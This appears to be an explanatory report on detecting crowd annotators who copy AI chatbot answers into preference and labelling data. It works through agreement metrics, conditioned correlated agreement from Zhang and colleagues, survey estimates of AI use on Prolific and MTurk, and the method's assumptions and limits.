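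Kappa, correlated agreement and the Gram determinant score all detect the constant herd, since they give no credit for agreement that comes from a fixed habit. The copying herd scores higher than the careful annotators on all three, because its answers change together from one response to the next, which these measures count as a sign of judgement.

The copying herd's kappa of 0.81 is also the correlation between two members' answers. If the answers are copies, ten of them are only about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, but a developer who assumed that the annotators had judged separately would see excellent agreement.

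The result changes if the herd is compared with someone outside it. Suppose the AI model gives the answer most careful people would give on only 70% of the responses, and the developer checks the herd against a careful annotator who hasn't seen the model's answers. The herd's Gram determinant score then falls from 0.041 to 0.005, a fifth of what the careful group gets from the same check. This follows from the way Chen and colleagues separate the quality of the labels from the quality of the observation. The score now depends on how well the copied answers match careful opinion. If the model matched careful opinion on 95% of the responses, the herd would score slightly higher than the careful annotators without having judged any of the responses.

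Paying annotators by correlated agreement could encourage copying. If an annotator's peers all copied a model that is right 70% of the time, she would earn an average of 0.14 points per question by answering carefully and 0.41 by copying the model too.

No refinement of these measures can solve the problem from the answers alone, because independent people who each gave the more common answer 95% of the time would produce the same answers as the copying herd, with the same probabilities. The developer needs either to know something about the source, as in the version of correlated agreement that corrects for a known shared signal, or to change what annotators see.

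A developer who supplies the suggestions can easily hide them from a random group of annotators, as Schroeder and colleagues did, or occasionally show a wrong one. If 40% of people choose a label without a suggestion and 80% choose it with one, the difference is more than four times its standard error with only 50 answers in each group. This doesn't work when annotators consult an AI model on their own, because the developer can't control what they see.

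## Separating human judgement from copied AI answers

An annotator who privately asks an AI model which of two responses is better, and then clicks on its choice, leaves almost no evidence of having done so. Software that detects AI writing relies on statistical differences in wording, so it can't be used on a click. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, offers a check that flags copying, pasting and tab switching, but only on free-text questions. Its other check covers all question types, but is meant to detect bots and automated agents rather than people who enter a chatbot's answer themselves.

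Agreement statistics can also miss copied AI answers. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced human annotators one at a time with an AI model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. For film ratings, agreement stayed within a set margin of its original level, so the model could take a person's place unnoticed. On data from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they could not establish that agreement stayed within the margin.

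### How often people use AI

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, gives direct evidence that people who train AI models do this. Cox reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to an internal document, reviewers of contractors' work should not use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Of these signs, only speed could reveal a copied click, because a click contains no text. The accounts come from a few anonymous contractors, so they don't show how common the practice is. Copying is also not the only problem, since another contractor admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response.

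Surveys have estimated how many participants use AI, but only for written answers. In the best-known estimate, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) concluded that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had used language models to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and flagged participants who copied and pasted text or ticked a box admitting to AI use. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, though the MTurk figure may include careless participants who ticked the box without reading it.

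Other figures fall between these extremes. About a third of Prolific users in a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use, mostly from writing style and unusually fast completion. Speed may be a poor clue, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

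Fully automated respondents seem to be much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes a study of 5,200 respondents that detected AI agents or bots in 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool.

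None of these studies measured how often people copy an AI model's choice between two options. Xu and Malkin say they cannot tell whether their participants copied AI answers to multiple-choice questions. Current chatbots correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension check, but only 67% of the suspected AI users passed it, compared with 91% of the other participants. Many of the suspected users had probably used AI for the written answers and then answered the multiple-choice questions carelessly themselves. Rates of AI use for written answers may therefore overstate how often people copy AI choices. But comparing two long AI responses takes more reading than a typical survey question, so annotators have more to gain from asking a chatbot.

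### Comparing people where the AI gave the same answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that needs only the clicks. They call an answer that takes little effort and that many annotators share a cheap signal. Ordinary correlated agreement rewards people who copy a cheap signal, as the copying herd showed. Their version, conditioned correlated agreement, removes this reward by comparing answers only among items to which an AI model gave the same answer. For two options, it works like this:

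1. The requester, who is paying for the answers, has an AI model answer the same items and sorts them into groups by its answer.
2. Within each group, the requester applies the ordinary rule: an annotator gains a point for matching a peer on the same item and loses a point for matching on two different items.
3. The requester averages the results within each group, then averages the groups, weighted by their share of the items.

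If Z is the AI model's answer, the expected score is

$$\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\big[P(\text{match on the same item} \mid Z=k) - P(\text{match on different items} \mid Z=k)\big]$$

The ordinary rule applies, except that the penalty item must come from the same group. With more than two options, the requester also works out separately for each group which answers count as a match.

In this version of the copying herd example, annotators choose between responses A and B. On each comparison, 90% of careful people prefer the same response, and the AI model picks that response 70% of the time. Copiers choose differently from the model 5% of the time. In the group where the model picks A, a careful annotator chooses A 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the time. Two careful annotators judging different items in this group will therefore match 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, of the time. When they judge the same item,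 they match 82% of the time.

Copiers choose A on 95% of the items in this group. Two copiers give the same answer on 90.5% of these items, but their answers to two different items match just as often, so the penalty cancels the bonus.

| Pair of annotators | Same item | Different items, any group | Ordinary score | Different items, same group | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | 55% | 0.27 |
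| Both copying | 90.5% | 50% | 0.41 | 90.5% | 0 |
| One of each | 64% | 50% | 0.14 | 64% | 0 |

The ordinary score ranks the copiers first. The conditioned score gives them nothing and costs the careful pair only a sixth of their score.

### What the method assumes

The copiers score exactly zero only because the model gave them and the requester the same answers. Language models often answer differently when asked twice. Suppose the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and the requester and two copiers each ask it separately. In the requester's A group, the model's usual answer is then B for one item in ten. Both copiers will probably answer B on those items, so their answers still vary together, and they score 0.12. With two options, copiers who ask the same model as the requester can never score more than 0.125 in this way, however inconsistent the model is, which is less than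 half the careful pair's score.

Zhang and colleagues use two assumptions, one much stronger than the other. The stronger one is that once the requester knows its own AI answer, a copied answer provides no further information about what careful people think or what another copier answered. If this holds exactly, no use of AI can earn more than honest judgement. That includes blending, in which an annotator forms an opinion and then combines it with the AI's answer, for example by calling a comment toxic if either she or the AI thinks so. If the assumption holds only approximately, blending can bring a small gain. Zhang and colleagues also construct cases in which blending earns more than honest judgement because copied answers remain linked even after the requester's AI answer is taken into account.

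The weaker assumption allows such links, but within the groups, the link between two careful people's answers must be stronger than both the link between two copiers' answers and the link between a copier's and a careful person's. Under this assumption, honesty pays more than what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which someone judges some of the items and copies the AI or clicks at random on the rest.

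The paper describes strategies that aren't naive as complex and impractical, which seems too optimistic. An annotator who asks a chatbot only when she can't decide is following a very simple strategy. But whether she copies depends on her own opinion of the item, so her strategy isn't naive in the paper's sense, and the guarantee under the weaker assumption doesn't cover it.

### Testing the assumptions

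Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions on two datasets of subjective judgements. In the first, five MTurk workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful or not, offensive or not, and toxic or not. The second, which matches the description of MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons of AI responses on a five-point scale.

The researchers asked five language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and small models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families) to answer every item three times. One answer represented the requester's, and the other two represented copiers' answers. The researchers then measured how strongly the answers varied together within the groups.

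The strong assumption failed because copied answers usually remained linked to one another and to human answers, even when the requester used the same model as the copiers. When the requester used a different model, the remaining link to human answers was often much stronger than it would be for random answers.

The weaker assumption mostly held when the requester and the copier used the same model. The table shows the results when everyone used GPT-4. By the paper's formula, these numbers are twice the scores in the worked example.

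| Judgement | Link between two GPT-4 answers | Link between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.029 | 0.165 |
| Offensive | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| Toxic | 0.104 | 0.199 |
| Preference between responses | 0.256 | 0.225 |

The last row is the only exception Zhang and colleagues found, but it matters for preference data. If most annotators copied GPT-4, they would score higher than honest annotators. The method can still work when copiers are rare, because a copier's peers are then mostly honest annotators. GPT-4's answers were less closely related to people's answers than people's answers were to each other, so the copier would score lower than those peers.

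### Catching simulated copiers

Nobody knows which annotators in the original data cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with three types of simulated cheater. Each type made up at most 20% of annotators. The first copied a language model's answer on every item. The second answered at random, in proportion to how common each label was. The third gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of items and answered at random on the rest.

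They compared their score with four others: output agreement, ordinary correlated agreement, a count of only the matches that differed from the AI's answer, and the Dawid-Skene method from 1979. Dawid-Skene alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each annotator's error rates until the estimates stop improving.

The researchers measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the averages for the preference data:

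| Model that copiers used | Ordinary correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new score was clearly better only at detecting copiers of GPT-4. For the other models, a method from 1979 did as well or slightly better without using any AI answers. This is probably because the weaker models often disagreed with people, so their copiers stood out as poor annotators. GPT-4's labels were more strongly related overall to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so its copiers looked like excellent annotators until the requester took GPT-4's answers into account.

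Conditioned correlated agreement was the most dependable method across all the tests. It had the best average, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of judgement. Its average never fell below 0.78, while each of the other methods fell to 0.68 or lower at least once. With 15% of annotators copying, it beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination, even when the requester had AI answers to only half of the items.

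A success rate of 0.85 is still too low to justify firing people. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators cheat, and the scores of cheaters and honest annotators follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flagged five of the cheaters would also flag about six honest annotators. Some of the errors behind the 0.85 figure may not be real, because some of the original annotators may have cheated, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

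### When the requester picks the wrong model

A requester usually doesn't know which model annotators are using. In the worked example, suppose the copiers and the requester use different models, and each model picks the popular response 70% of the time. If the two models agree on 80% of the comparisons, a pair of copiers scores 0.26, almost as much as a careful pair. If the models agree on only 70%, the copiers score 0.34, which is more than a careful pair. A single copier paired with careful peers would score only about 0.06 at 80% agreement, so using the wrong model does the most damage when copying is widespread.

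Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each model that annotators might use and keeping the lowest. Careful people should score well with every model, but copiers should score badly with at least one. This worked in a test where each copier used one of two models. However, the requester had answers from both, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone copies from a model the requester hasn't included.

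Older methods could catch copiers as outliers if each copier used a different model, because their answers would have less in common. But the five tested models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The best current models may agree more closely with one another and with people, so the older methods might no longer catch these copiers.

### Honest people who agree with the AI

An annotator who sincerely agrees with the AI on every item leaves the same record as a copier and also scores zero. Even people who only usually agree with the AI lose much of their score. This is what a careful pair would earn in the worked example as the model gets better at picking the popular response:

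| How often the AI picks the popular response | Careful pair's conditioned score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.06 |

The annotators are equally careful in every row. Their score falls because it measures only what their answers add to the AI's. That is a reasonable way to value a dataset, since a developer can get the AI's answers without paying annotators, but a less reasonable way to judge the annotators themselves. If scores fall over time, a developer cannot tell whether more annotators have begun to copy the AI or the AI has come closer to the annotators' tastes.

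Small scores are also harder to distinguish from chance. At 95%, the careful pair scores 0.06, half of what copiers can score with a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for tasks where human judgement is still the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong correlations if AI becomes much better than people.

### Other shared sources

Conditioning on an AI model's answer removes only the agreement between annotators that the answer explains. Suppose two annotators always pick the longer response, and the AI picks it 65% of the time. The annotators match on every item, but their answers to different items with the same AI answer match only 54.5% of the time. The difference between these rates gives them a score of 0.46, far higher than the careful pair's.

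Z doesn't have to come from an AI model, though. The requester could group the comparisons by which response is longer, and annotators who go by length would then score zero. Taking the lowest score over several groupings could catch both these annotators and those who copy an AI. But this only works for sources the requester has thought of, and each grouping also removes some honest agreement.

A written guideline is a special case because the requester may want annotators to follow it. If it tells them to prefer responses that cite sources, grouping by which response cites sources would give a score of zero to annotators who follow the guideline perfectly. That score would make sense for a developer who wants people's own opinions, but not for one who wants annotators to extend the designers' judgement, which is the first of Coyne's three roles.

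The method works worst when annotators can see how others voted. Suppose the screen shows the majority choice of five earlier annotators who judged carefully and separately. In the worked example, that majority would pick the popular response 99% of the time. After grouping by the displayed choice, two careful annotators would score only about 0.01, so it would take a very large number of comparisons to distinguish them from annotators who copied the displayed choice. Hiding the display from a random group of annotators would reveal its influence much more easily.
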